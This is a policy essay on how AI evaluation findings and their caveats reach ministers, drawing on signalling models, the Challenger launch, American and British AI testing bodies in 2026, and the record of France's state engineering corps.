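| 0.25 | N = 1 gives 0 | N = 2 gives exactly 1 | 1 | None |

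With a gap of 0.25, the expert sends the same message whatever the danger is, so the minister learns nothing from it. With a gap of 0.05, the "high" message covers everything from 0.47 to 1, so the minister can't tell whether the danger is moderate or extreme.

If an official leans the other way, perhaps hoping for a job with the developer, the pattern reverses. With a gap of the same size, the official's "low" message would cover everything from 0 to 0.53, which is too vague to offer much reassurance.

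Gailmard and Patty argue that officials with strong views are the most likely to become experts, but in the model those views also make their advice less informative. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) showed that a superior may do better to let such an expert decide. With a gap of 0.05 between their preferences, the minister's average loss is about 0.016 when relying on the three messages and 0.0025 when the expert decides, because the expert's choice is always wrong by the same small amount. A minister could reasonably delegate whether to retest an AI model or demand more records. Few would delegate the decision to block a major product, and in many cases they could not legally do so.

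The model's least realistic assumption is that the minister cannot check anything. An evaluator can hand over logs, and someone else can repeat the test. But if nobody near the minister can read the logs, the situation is close to the one Crawford and Sobel described.

### Why subordinates echo their superiors

An expert with no agenda may still tell superiors what they already think. Canice Prendergast explained why in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). When superiors cannot see how carefully a subordinate has worked, they have to judge the work against their own information. A subordinate who has some idea of what they believe will then move the report towards that belief.

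Suppose an evaluator's tests suggest a 40 per cent chance that a model's safeguards will fail, and she has heard that the head of the agency thinks the chance is about 10 per cent. If her result and the rumour are equally good guides to what the head will eventually conclude, the safest figure for her to report is the average, 25 per cent. The head may then take that figure as partial confirmation of the original view, even though that view was given half the weight in calculating it.

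Stronger rewards make this worse. In Prendergast's model, they encourage the subordinate to work harder at finding the truth but also to slant the report toward the superior's view, so an organisation may do better with weaker rewards and more honest reports. The problem disappears if the subordinate has no idea what the superior thinks, because her own result is then her best guess at what the superior will find. An agency could apply this simply by having evaluators file their results before they talk to senior managers.

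### How a corps could help or hurt

If corps members worked in several ministries, a warning could reach the minister by more than one route. Suppose a second chain of four layers runs through a corps member in the health ministry who has read the same evaluation. If each chain delivers 41 per cent of the caveats, independently of the other, about 65 per cent arrive by at least one route. That is slightly more than would arrive if the government removed two layers from the original chain.

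A shared vocabulary would also help. An official who knows why 60 runs leave so much uncertainty is less likely to delete the range. If trained officials kept 90 per cent of the caveats at each step instead of 80, 66 per cent would get through one chain, and 88 per cent would get through at least one of two independent chains.

The calculation assumes that the two chains drop caveats independently, and the same training can remove that independence. If the corps school teaches that an agent's apparent awareness of a test is usually meaningless, members everywhere will drop caveats about it. Suppose 15 per cent of all caveats fall under this or similar doctrine. Two chains will then deliver about 75 per cent of caveats overall, up from 41 per cent without training, but none of those that the doctrine dismisses. Untrained officials, who dropped caveats more or less at random, would have let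 41 per cent of these through. The minister would be better informed on most days but much more exposed to a mistake in the teaching. Critics have made the same charge about the shared doctrine of French nuclear policy.

*A Model of Expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, models a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn, each with preferences that bias their advice. Consulting both always helps if the experts lean in opposite directions, but the second adds nothing if they lean the same way. Two members of the same corps may share a bias, in which case a minister would learn more from one of them and a sceptic from a university.

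Letting a central corps office decide promotions would protect members from ministers, but Prendergast's argument would then apply to the senior members who run that office. If they built their reputations on a particular way of testing models, a junior member who finds a flaw in it has a strong reason to understate it.

Under the second route, corps members might also pass results to friends in other ministries. Companies often share models and results under confidentiality agreements, so developers could reasonably respond by limiting what they gave the institute. The government would therefore have to set up this route formally, with named readers in each ministry who had permission to see evaluations.

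### The Challenger launch decision

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven on 28 January 1986, the morning after engineers argued against the launch. In the cold, rubber rings called O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, recommended waiting until the booster joints were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then talked privately with their engineers, overruled them and told NASA to go ahead. The Marshall managers did not tell the two officials above them in the launch decision, Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, about the dispute. The Rogers Commission, the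 presidential inquiry into the accident, concluded that the people who decided to launch had not known of Thiokol's initial recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition. It thought they were highly unlikely to have launched if they had known all the facts.

The objection failed at two levels. Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation against launching, and Marshall's managers reported Thiokol's approval to their superiors without mentioning that the company had opposed the launch a few hours earlier. A rule requiring managers to send unresolved objections to the top would have dealt with the second failure, and probably with the first.

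It is less clear that more expertise would have helped, because nearly everyone on the call was an engineer. The engineers also presented their evidence badly. They concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather, and left out the flights without damage. The commission compared all the flights and found damage on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above, but on all 4 at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would be about 1 in 300. Training in measurement might have led the engineers to make that comparison before the launch, though the right comparison is easier to choose after an accident.

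The sociologist Diane Vaughan identified a slower cause in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Over several years, engineers and managers at both organisations saw seals come back damaged from successful flights and gradually came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. She called this the "normalization of deviance". This is a real example of the corps's doctrine problem, since specialists in two organisations shared a technical language and the wrong belief that came with it. A second channel staffed by similar engineers might well have passed on the same reassurance.

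One disaster cannot show how often such objections are right, and nobody has an equally detailed record of the launches that went well despite engineers' objections.

### The American testing centre in 2026

Aldrich and Moore never heard the objection. CAISSI's problem in 2026 was that senior officials knew of its work but could ignore it, keep it private or replace the person in charge.

In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer linked his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. In May, on White House instructions, the centre took down an announcement about its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, and other officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out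 a new executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times and based on unnamed sources, gives this account and adds that testing continued internally. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

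Results did reach senior people during this period. By the time the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what they could do, and his staff appear to have tested the model days before it went offline. Transformer nevertheless concluded that the tests had little influence and that the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and Sacks.

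Critics fear that officials will alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Defenders reply that a unit close to the president might gain prominence and perhaps funding. Officials who wanted security agencies to have more say could also argue that publishing a report on a model's ability to attack computers would help attackers.

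As the defenders point out, an informal report to the White House skips both NIST and the Commerce Department, so more of its caveats should survive. But this works only if the staff still write the caveats down. Their reports go to the same White House that dismissed a director in four days and whose opinion of Anthropic is well known. Prendergast would expect people to shade their findings in almost exactly this situation. Because publication has stopped, outsiders cannot compare the centre's results with what officials say about them.

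This is a reason to worry, but no public source shows that anyone changed a finding. The claim about the new reporting line rests on two anonymous people who no longer work in government. Stopping publication seems the more serious change, because a published assessment would expose interference no matter who the centre reported to.

A corps would have changed only some of this. Burns would have kept his rank and salary but still lost the post. A corps might have made more difference to the officials receiving the findings. Cairncross, a former Republican Party official, promised at his confirmation to offset his lack of cybersecurity experience by taking expert advice. People around him later felt that his work on the executive order exposed gaps in his understanding, according to Outlook India's *How Sean Cairncross Fell Out Of Favour With The Trump*, which reported his departure in November.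 A corps member on his staff could have explained what the centre's assessments did and did not show. That would have helped an official who misunderstood the evidence, but not one who understood it and wanted something else. As Transformer pointed out, nobody in the federal government is legally required to listen to the centre.

### Britain's AI Taskforce

In July 2026 Britain also moved its testers closer to the head of government, but as part of a public reorganisation. In *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the Cabinet Office announced a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. Vallance reports directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, while the Taskforce reports to the cabinet secretary, who heads the civil service, and to Narayan, who attends cabinet. A senior official, Ollie Ilott, leads its staff,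 according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Responsibility for UK AISI moved to the same central office. The science department, which had housed the institute, ceased to be a separate department, according to Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026).

The institute's testers already had a link to the prime minister through one person, Jade Leung. She was the institute's chief technology officer and became his AI adviser in August 2025. She reported directly to him and divided her time between his office and the institute, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

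A letter that the institute sent Prime Minister Burnham in late November shows that a finding can reach Parliament with its main caveat intact when the chain is short. On 30 November he read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* both quote him reading the institute's conclusion that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, and its caveat that it remained "highly uncertain" about this.

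Later accounts soon left out the institute's caveat that it was highly uncertain. 10 Downing Street's summary of the hearing, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, omitted it when warning that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* also omitted it when describing the institute's conclusion. But Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter, so anyone could compare these accounts with the original.

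The letter was an easy test, because Burnham wanted to make AI safety a theme of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A finding that embarrassed the government would be a harder one. The Taskforce's remit is growth, better public services and wider use of AI. If the institute found a serious fault in a system that the Taskforce wanted hospitals to adopt, the people responsible for adoption would have a reason to play it down. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, they would have their own gap b. Leung's two posts remove a layer, but one person's judgement then affects both what the institute reports and how the Taskforce receives it.

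Access in Britain also depends on individual politicians. Burnham told the MPs that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the cabinet, and that he was now "extremely relieved" to have done so. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. A prime minister who had not been persuaded might never have asked for the letter. Britain built this short route without a corps, so a government that mainly wants its testers to be heard can start by changing its reporting lines.

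### Private advice in Paris and Brussels

Technical findings can also reach policymakers through people outside government. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), has spent much of the past two years advising French and European officials. He estimates that the public does not see about 70 per cent of CeSIA's work, which consists largely of memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker.

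Segerie argues that because the executive mostly controls AI policy in France, briefing the two or three advisers who matter there is a better use of time than trying to persuade a whole parliament. He found that arriving with an urgent message often fails, and that someone who insists on it at the first meeting may not get another. He recommends finding out what an official is working on that month and helping with it, even if the subject is only loosely connected to safety. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question about a serious risk, and will then trust the answer.

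He cites a modest result from CeSIA's work on the questions that AI companies answer under the G7's Hiroshima Process, a voluntary reporting scheme. CeSIA made sure the questions covered whistleblower protection and the level at which a model's risks become unreasonable.

Someone who works in the same French policy circles replied that unseen advice has no means of correction, because if a private memo is wrong, nobody criticises it in public and its author's reputation does not suffer. A weak memo could also make the few key officials less willing to hear from anyone else. The critic added that trusted advisers are under pressure not to raise anything disturbing, so they may end up holding policy back. The critic wanted advisers to keep working with officials but to explain their reasoning openly enough for others to examine it.

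Segerie accepts much of this. He says an adviser who never explains the real risks becomes a flatterer, and an election can suddenly end an adviser's access to the executive. He does not claim to know how much difference CeSIA's advice has made.

A corps member in a minister's private office would be much the same kind of trusted helper, with the same temptation to stay agreeable. But the state can impose conditions that it cannot easily impose on a charity. It can require the corps member to file each piece of technical advice with the reasons for it, and to let colleagues from another institution review a sample every year. If the corps member advised that a model was safe and it then caused an accident, an investigator could find out who had believed what.

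### Dissent, publication and direct access

The easiest way to protect caveats is to forbid officials from summarising them away. The evaluator could write one page with the result, its uncertainty and any disagreement among the testers. Officials at each layer could attach comments but could not edit the page. In the hospital example, the minister would receive all five caveats, however many people had handled the paper. The page would have to stay short, and the minister might still not read it.

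Some disagreements need to be resolved as well as reported. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) designed safeguards for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. She distinguishes dissent channels that only pass an objection to leaders from those that must resolve it, and prefers the second kind for technical disputes. Her main model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing professional opinions, in which a panel of three people, ideally experts from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews the objection, and the objector can appeal.

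Many staff will not use such a channel if they fear for their careers. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that retaliation has sometimes occurred even though most agencies forbid it. She proposes having a surrogate present the case so that the objector can stay anonymous. American law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but such a danger is hard to prove for an AI system whose risks nobody can measure well. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

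A corps should include outsiders on these panels. Three graduates of the corps school would be poor judges of an objection that the school taught everyone a bad method. One seat could go to a university scientist and another to an evaluator from another country's institute.

A duty to publish gives critics outside government something to check. UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, which first appeared in December 2025 and is meant to be published regularly, is close to a model for such a duty. It gives test results without recommending policies, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and that makes it easier for ministers to tolerate. Readers need its findings in full, since part of a finding can mislead. The time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose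 about fortyfold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, but they could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested.

A regular report can still stop if ministers lose interest. A stronger rule would require publication within, say, 90 days unless a minister gave written reasons for a delay, so officials could no longer halt it with a private instruction. The institute could leave out details that would help an attacker and send the full version to a committee of legislators with security clearance. In the United States, Congress could add such a duty to the AI Security and Innovation Act, a pending bill that would write CAISI's existing role into law.

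Even two layers may be too slow in an emergency. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, an American system set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence warnings to the president and other top officials. Within a year, delivery time to the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. Any official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it to its final recipients. CRITIC messages took priority over less urgent traffic.

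An AI version would need a strict definition of an emergency. Suppose an institute produces 2,000 test results a year, one of which shows an immediate danger. If evaluators wrongly classed 1 per cent of the others as emergencies, the minister would get about 20 false alarms for each real one, and would soon stop answering. If a second evaluator had to repeat the test before anyone alerted the minister, and made mistakes independently at the same rate, false alarms would fall to about one every five years. The second test would take time, so officials could warn the minister's staff that a check was under way.

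The head of the testing body should also have a legal right to see the minister without going through the department, much as the head of the US Navy's reactor programme can go directly to senior leaders. This right is useful mainly because other officials know about it. They have less reason to delay an awkward report if the minister could hear about it at any time.

Staff need practice with all these routes. The State Department runs exercises in which staff try to deliver a CRITIC message in under ten minutes. A similar drill for AI should include the private office, because fast delivery is wasted if the official on duty at night doesn't know whether to wake the minister.

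## What France's state engineering corps achieved and where they failed

France's technical corps date from the eighteenth century, so they provide the longest record of how state-trained engineers perform. Their defenders usually cite first the nuclear power stations that France built after 1974 and Minitel, an online network that reached French homes in the early 1980s. Critics cite the same two programmes, because France later struggled to build one more reactor and was slow to adopt the internet.

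### How the Corps des Mines works today

The Corps des Mines began with mining engineers, but its members now work mainly on industry, energy, digital technology and finance. It has absorbed the state's telecommunications engineers and insurance inspectors, according to the *Corps des Mines* page of Mines Paris, the school that trains its recruits.

About 18 people join the Corps des mines each year. Ten come from École polytechnique, France's most prestigious engineering school; two from the écoles normales supérieures, which train researchers; and two from the Mines and Télécom engineering schools (Mines Paris, *Le Corps des mines*, 2024). The other four already have work experience and join for the last year of training.

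Polytechnique students choose a corps in the order of their final class ranking. *Réforme de la haute fonction publique* (Berger, Guillou and Lavenir, 2022), an official review of the technical corps, found that the Corps des Mines always recruits from the top twenty, even though the reviewers considered its pay uncompetitive. The average in the lowest grade was €68,619 a year before tax. Young engineers told the reviewers they were drawn by public service, prestige and the promise of early responsibility. But one student thought it was crazy to recruit somebody for life without ever meeting them.

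Training takes about three years. Recruits spend 21 months working in companies, first in France or nearby and then abroad, and only about four months on technical courses. Another eight months go to business, public administration and a dissertation on a policy question. Because recruits have already studied mathematics and science for years, this balance may suit future managers, but it would not suit AI evaluators. None of the current technical courses is specifically about AI.

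Each year, the corps's head of personnel lists the first posts that best fit the government's priorities and the recruits' wishes. Most new members manage technical staff in a regional office or an independent authority, or work on digital projects in a ministry. Berger and colleagues found that the technical corps centrally control only this first posting. After that, the managers of the Corps des Mines advise members, keep in touch with employers and plan who could succeed whom in key jobs, but they do not assign members to posts. The world's best-known technical corps therefore has a weaker central office than a corps would have under the full model.

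Members also owe the state a period of service, which the 2012 version of the French government's *Décret n° 2009-63 du 16 janvier 2009* (2009) set at eight years after training. They normally had to serve four years before they could take leave or a secondment. Those who broke the commitment had to repay a sum based on their training costs, their pay as students and the time they had already served. Berger and colleagues gave the commitment as ten years for the technical corps in general. A 2025 decree has since changed the statutes.

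France has three other senior technical corps. Armament engineers belong to the military and run weapons programmes. The engineers of bridges, waters and forests work on infrastructure, the environment and farming. The statistics corps staffs the national statistics office (INSEE) and ministries' statistical departments.

| Corps | Recruits in 2020 | Share who move to private firms |
|---|---|---|
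| Mines | 18 | 40–60%, mostly after 6 to 12 years in government |
| Armament | 32 | 20–40%, usually late in their careers |
| Bridges, waters and forests | 53 | 10–25% |
| Statistics | 28 | 5–20% |

The figures come from Berger and colleagues, and the ranges reflect differences between entry years.

### The nuclear programme after 1974

In March 1974, a few months after the price of oil had soared, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that France would start building thirteen large reactors within two years. The state electricity company, EDF, connected 58 reactors of the same general type to the grid between 1977 and 1999, including six it had ordered before the plan. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from about 8 per cent in 1974 to about three-quarters by 1990.

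EDF typically built the early reactors in five or six years, but the last four took roughly nine to twelve and a half years. The Court of Accounts, which audits public spending, calculated in 2012 that construction costs had risen from €1.07 million per megawatt at Fessenheim, the first station, to €2.06 million at Chooz, one of the last, in 2010 euros. Arnulf Grubler, an energy researcher, had earlier estimated that real costs more than tripled, but he had to infer them from EDF's yearly investment, whereas the Court could use the company's accounts.

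Much of the increase came from design changes. Civaux, which followed Chooz and used the same design, cost €1.37 million per megawatt. EDF saved money when it repeated a design, which it could do because it was the only buyer and ordered reactors in series.

Corps engineers held senior positions on every side of the programme. André Giraud, a Mines engineer, ran the Atomic Energy Commission, the state's nuclear research body, from 1970 to 1978 and then became industry minister. Michel Hug, from the bridges corps, directed construction at EDF for most of the 1970s. The safety inspectorate, set up in 1973, was part of the industry ministry and took its leaders from the Corps des Mines. An official who saw a problem at a reactor site could telephone someone with the same training at the utility or the ministry, which must have saved months of argument over technical basics.

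But in the 1960s, engineers at EDF and the Atomic Energy Commission fought over which type of reactor to build, as the historian Gabrielle Hecht describes in *The Radiance of France* (1998). The Commission wanted its own gas-cooled design, while EDF came to prefer an American one. The engineers could not settle the dispute, so President Pompidou's government chose the American design in 1969. The fast construction that followed depended on that political decision. Marcel Boiteux, who ran EDF when Messmer announced the plan, was an economist from outside the corps.

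When the engineers did agree, few people were in a position to challenge them. Parliament held no real debate before the 1974 plan, and the inspectorate belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Planners expected uranium to become scarce, so France built Superphénix, a large reactor meant to produce more nuclear fuel than it consumed. Uranium stayed cheap, the reactor worked only intermittently, and the government decided to close it in 1997. The Court of Accounts put the total cost at about 60 billion francs. Planners also overestimated demand for electricity, and by the late 1980s France had more reactors than it needed.

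An AI safety corps would run the same risk if its members advised the minister, bought AI systems for hospitals and inspected the companies that sold them. They would understand one another quickly, but an inspector who doubted a system would be contradicting colleagues who had recommended it.

### Flamanville 3

EDF began building a new type of reactor, Flamanville 3, in Normandy in December 2007. It expected to finish in 2012 for €3.3 billion. The reactor first supplied electricity in December 2024, and EDF's estimate of the construction cost had risen to €13.2 billion in 2015 money. The Court of Accounts put the total, including financing costs, at €23.7 billion in 2023 money.

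The government and EDF had asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker Peugeot Citroën, to explain what went wrong. In his October 2019 report, Folz blamed unrealistic initial estimates, detailed designs that were far from ready when work began, and poor project management in which nobody had clear overall responsibility. EDF also had difficult relations with its contractors and had to adapt to new rules on pressurised equipment. Folz added that the whole industry had lost skills, most visibly in welding. EDF had to redo many welds on the main steam pipes because they fell short of a demanding standard that it had set itself but not properly communicated to its suppliers.

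France began building Flamanville 3 more than sixteen years after it began building its previous reactor. The corps recruited some of the country's best students throughout that time, so France kept its supply of nuclear officials. But welders and site managers retired, and secure state careers cannot preserve skills that nobody is practising.

An AI corps whose members mostly read other people's evaluations could develop the same problem. After ten years without running a difficult test, they might still write good regulations but be unable to tell how long a test should take or where a contractor is likely to cut corners. They would need to keep running some tests themselves, even if an outside body could run them more cheaply.

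Folz was a Mines engineer, which weakens the claim that corps members always protect one another, although the failure was already obvious when he wrote his report.

### Minitel

In the early 1970s, many French households waited years for a telephone line. The state's telecommunications engineers, who then had their own corps, connected most of the country within about a decade. Under their director, Gérard Théry, they also looked for new uses for the network and proposed replacing the printed telephone directory with Minitel, a small terminal with a screen and keyboard that the state would lend to households for free.

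After trials near Paris and in Brittany, Minitel terminals spread across the country in the 1980s. People used them to look up phone numbers, book trains, check bank accounts and chat with strangers, often about sex. The telephone administration charged for many services by the minute, added the cost to the user's phone bill and passed part of the money to the company that ran the service. A small firm could therefore sell something online without collecting payments itself. By the late 1990s Minitel had about 9 million terminals and 25 million users, in a country of about 60 million.

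Julien Mailland and Kevin Driscoll argued in *Minitel: Welcome to the Internet* (2017) that Minitel was more open than its reputation suggests. The state controlled the network and the billing, but private companies invented most of the services. Designing a market for these services as well as the technical system was a real achievement for the engineers.

They were less good at recognising what would replace Minitel. In the 1970s Louis Pouzin built Cyclades, a French research network that influenced the designers of the internet. The telecommunications administration preferred its own, more centrally controlled technology, and Cyclades lost its funding. In 1994 Théry told the government in a report that the internet was poorly suited to commercial services. He judged it by what Minitel did well, such as billing and security. He supported other new technology, and in the same report he urged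 the state to bring optical fibre to every home by 2015. In 1997 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin said Minitel risked holding back new applications, and it closed in 2012.

Someone who has built a successful system is poorly placed to judge its replacement. So if an AI corps designed national safety tests, the government should ask outsiders every few years whether the tests still measure anything useful.

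### What came from the corps and what came from centralisation

France in the 1970s had one electricity company, one telephone administration and a strong executive. Any group of competent engineers could have built faster there than in a country with dozens of utilities and hostile local governments. Other countries give a rough idea of how much the corps added:

| Country | State engineering corps | One main national buyer | Nuclear record |
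|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | Yes | 58 reactors connected between 1977 and 1999 |
| South Korea | No close equivalent | Yes | More than 20 reactors at fairly stable cost |
| Britain | No | Yes, in England and Wales | 14 advanced gas-cooled reactors in several designs, with long delays |
| Spain | Yes | No, several utilities | About ten reactors, and a halt to several others in 1984 |

South Korea's record suggests that a country can build reactors quickly without a corps if one buyer keeps ordering similar designs. Britain also had a single buyer but let rival groups of companies design different versions of its new reactor, and the first station it ordered took about eighteen years to produce power. Spain still has ten corps of state engineers, according to Berger and colleagues, yet its civil service is known as a fallback when private employers are struggling. A comparison of four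 countries with different politics cannot settle the question, but neither a corps nor a single buyer seems to have been enough alone.

The corps deserves more of the credit, and the blame, for Minitel. Centralisation alone cannot explain why the service succeeded, because Britain and West Germany also had state telephone monopolies and launched similar services. Britain's Prestel never had much more than 90,000 subscribers. French engineers made the two choices that mattered most, which were to give the terminals away and to handle the billing.

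The corps most plausibly helped both programmes by making the state an informed buyer. Berger and colleagues reported that the heads of multinational companies in defence, aviation and nuclear safety thought French officials technically excellent compared with their counterparts abroad. These executives had dealt with several governments, so their opinion has some value, but they may be biased because they also sell to the French state and some French companies in these industries are led by corps members.

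This makes the French experience less encouraging for AI safety than it first appears. Control over industry made the French engineers so effective. An AI corps would lack that control, because no government is the only buyer of advanced AI and none can order companies to build a standard model.

### Moving to private firms

The French call a move from the civil service to business pantouflage. It is most common among Mines engineers, and according to the leaflet from Mines Paris, only 700 of the corps's 1,200 members are active in the administration.

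Requiring engineers to repay money does little to stop them from leaving. The sum owed for leaving early, known as the pantoufle, ranged in 2022 from nothing in the armament corps to €49,657 in the bridges corps, which a large AI company could easily cover. Most Mines engineers who leave have served for six to twelve years, so many owe little or nothing.

Corps members join a powerful network. The Conversation reported in 2021 that 13 of the 40 companies in France's main share index had chief executives from Polytechnique or the École nationale d'administration (ENA), which then trained senior generalists. In *Social Networks in The Boardroom*, Kramarz and Thesmar (2006) tested whether such ties affect who supervises companies. They collected data on the chief executives and outside directors of all firms listed in Paris between 1992 and 2003, using *Who's Who* and alumni directories to identify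 where each had studied and whether they had worked for the state.

Directors are supposed to supervise the chief executive, so it matters if the chief executive picks friends. But former officials may be appointed because they make good directors, or because some companies, such as those the state once owned, need people who know the government. To allow for both, Kramarz and Thesmar tested whether a person was more likely to sit on a company's board when its chief executive came from the same network. They accounted for that person's general chances of becoming a director and for how often that company appointed people from the network in general.

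The pattern held for former civil servants from either school. It did not hold for Polytechnique graduates who had never worked for the state, so sharing a school was not enough. Civil service careers seem to have created the tie, and a corps is meant to build this kind of shared identity.

Former officials ran 12 per cent of the listed firms, which held 65 per cent of the assets. They were less likely than other chief executives to lose their jobs when their company did badly. They also sat on more outside boards, and the more seats they held, the less profitable their own company was. Investors reacted less favourably to their acquisitions. Their companies were less profitable on average, but the difference was statistically significant only for former officials who had advised a minister, about half the group.

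The evidence on hiring is stronger than the evidence on profits, because former officials may have taken over companies that were already struggling or that politicians still expected to protect jobs. The study also covers former officials from both schools, only some of whom belonged to the Corps des Mines. Its most useful lesson for AI safety is that a director can meet every formal test of independence and still hesitate to challenge someone from the same network. An inspector might also hesitate to challenge a former corps colleague who ran safety at an AI company.

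The corps replies that members who move into business take their competence and sense of public duty with them. The leaflet calls them "ingénieurs citoyens", or citizen engineers, who continue to work for the general interest. Berger and colleagues wanted more engineers to spend time in companies, at least early in their careers. They admired a scheme that sends young armament engineers to a defence company for a time while they keep their pay and promotion rights, and proposed similar stays of two or three years for the other corps.

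Some engineers who leave the state bring knowledge back. Bertrand Rondepierre, an armament engineer, left for Google and returned to head the armed forces ministry's AI agency when it opened in 2024. Few officials without that experience would know as much about how a large AI laboratory works. But we cannot tell from his case how many return, and the argument is much weaker for the many who leave for good.

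Banning such moves would probably force the corps to pay more or accept weaker candidates. Top students at Polytechnique accept modest state pay partly because the corps can also lead to a business career, as the leaflet advertises. A government that wants AI inspectors to stay should expect to pay more to keep them, and cannot assume that the French corps would keep its prestige if its careers became less lucrative.

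### The reform of 2021–22

President Macron announced a reform of the senior civil service in April 2021, amid public anger at an elite that seemed remote. The government replaced ENA with a new school, the Institut national du service public. It also created a general corps of senior officials, the administrateurs de l'État, who belong to no single ministry (French government, 2021). Ministers began to phase out some older bodies, including the corps of prefects, the state's representatives in the regions. A report to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, found the reform broadly sensible but warned that replacing ENA had not gone smoothly and that standards of professional skill had to stay high.

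Reforming the technical corps took longer. The prime minister asked Berger and colleagues to compare three options: keep the four corps, merge them into one, or fold them into the new general corps. They thought young engineers would find the general corps least attractive. A single technical corps would make coordination easier but might lose the appeal of the old names, while keeping four risked leaving the old barriers in place.

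Their main complaint was that nobody in the government had a clear view of which technical skills the state would need. The Corps des Mines managed individual careers best of the four, and its succession plans protected key knowledge in fields such as nuclear safety. But plans for replacing today's experts tend to reproduce today's jobs, and many of the people interviewed said the corps had underestimated what the digital revolution would require.

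Figures that the reviewers called rough show that only 6 per cent of the corps engineers under 35 who worked for the state were in digital technology. Infrastructure had 23 per cent, even though local authorities had long since taken over much of that work. Berger and colleagues proposed seven fields of expertise, one of them digital. Each would have a manager, independent of the employing ministries, who would forecast needs, recruit and guide careers.

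The government kept all four corps. Its *Décret no 2025-822 du 12 août 2025* (2025), in force since December 2025, gives them the same three grades and conditions for promotion. Engineers need at least six years' service and one change of post or employer to reach the second grade, and sixteen years and a further move to reach the third. A joint council attached to the prime minister adds up the ministries' recruitment needs and proposes how to run promotions. But ministers still decide on individual careers, and Polytechnique students still enter by class rank, although the reviewers had wanted rank to be only one criterion among several.

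The decree does open every corps to people with doctorates and to candidates with six years' professional experience. This could help recruit AI researchers, since many of the best have doctorates and few want to become students again. But the number of places matters more than the right to apply, and for 2026 the French Ministry of the Economy offered one place in the Corps des Mines to holders of a doctorate, across all its fields.

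The promotion rule could also hurt a testing body. An excellent evaluator who wanted to reach the second grade would have to move elsewhere, perhaps just as she had become useful. A government copying the rule should let a move between two testing teams count.

### Whether the corps made France better at AI safety

Despite its technical corps, France was not among the first countries to take severe AI risks seriously, which suggests that such corps do not make governments alert to new technical dangers. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted putting binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act and preferred codes of conduct. Mistral, the leading French developer, also lobbied against the rules.

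In September 2023 the French government appointed a committee on generative AI, mostly academics and people from industry, including Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. Its March 2024 report made 25 recommendations, mostly about investment, training and computing power. In summer 2024, someone who had been working with the government on AI since January wrote that the committee had treated current models' abilities as fixed and had been too dismissive of the risks. The writer, who was confident about the facts but less so about how to interpret them, blamed a shortage of advocates more than closed minds. France had perhaps twenty people working on AI safety, and hardly anyone had made the case for it to the government.

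That account describes France before it had a testing institute. The government set up INESIA on 31 January 2025, more than a year after Britain founded its institute, by linking existing public bodies. Ten days later it hosted the third in the series of international meetings that began in Britain as the AI Safety Summit. The French organisers renamed it the AI Action Summit and divided it into five themes, including work and culture. President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. About sixty countries and organisations signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text did not deal adequately with national security or give enough practical clarity on global governance.

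By early 2025 France had accepted that the state should evaluate AI systems, but its leaders still cared more about attracting companies. Not everyone regards that as a failure. In *The French Economy's Secret Weapon*, Cowen praised France's competent civil service and noted that the European rules did not ban open-source AI. He attributed this partly to the French government's wish to protect Mistral. If he is right, French officials effectively helped keep such a ban out of the rules, which many AI safety researchers wish they had not tried to do.

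Most of this was not the corps' fault. The president and his ministers chose the priorities, and in a system as centralised as France's, a sceptical president has more influence than a few hundred engineers. Merging the corps would not have changed Macron's hopes for Mistral.

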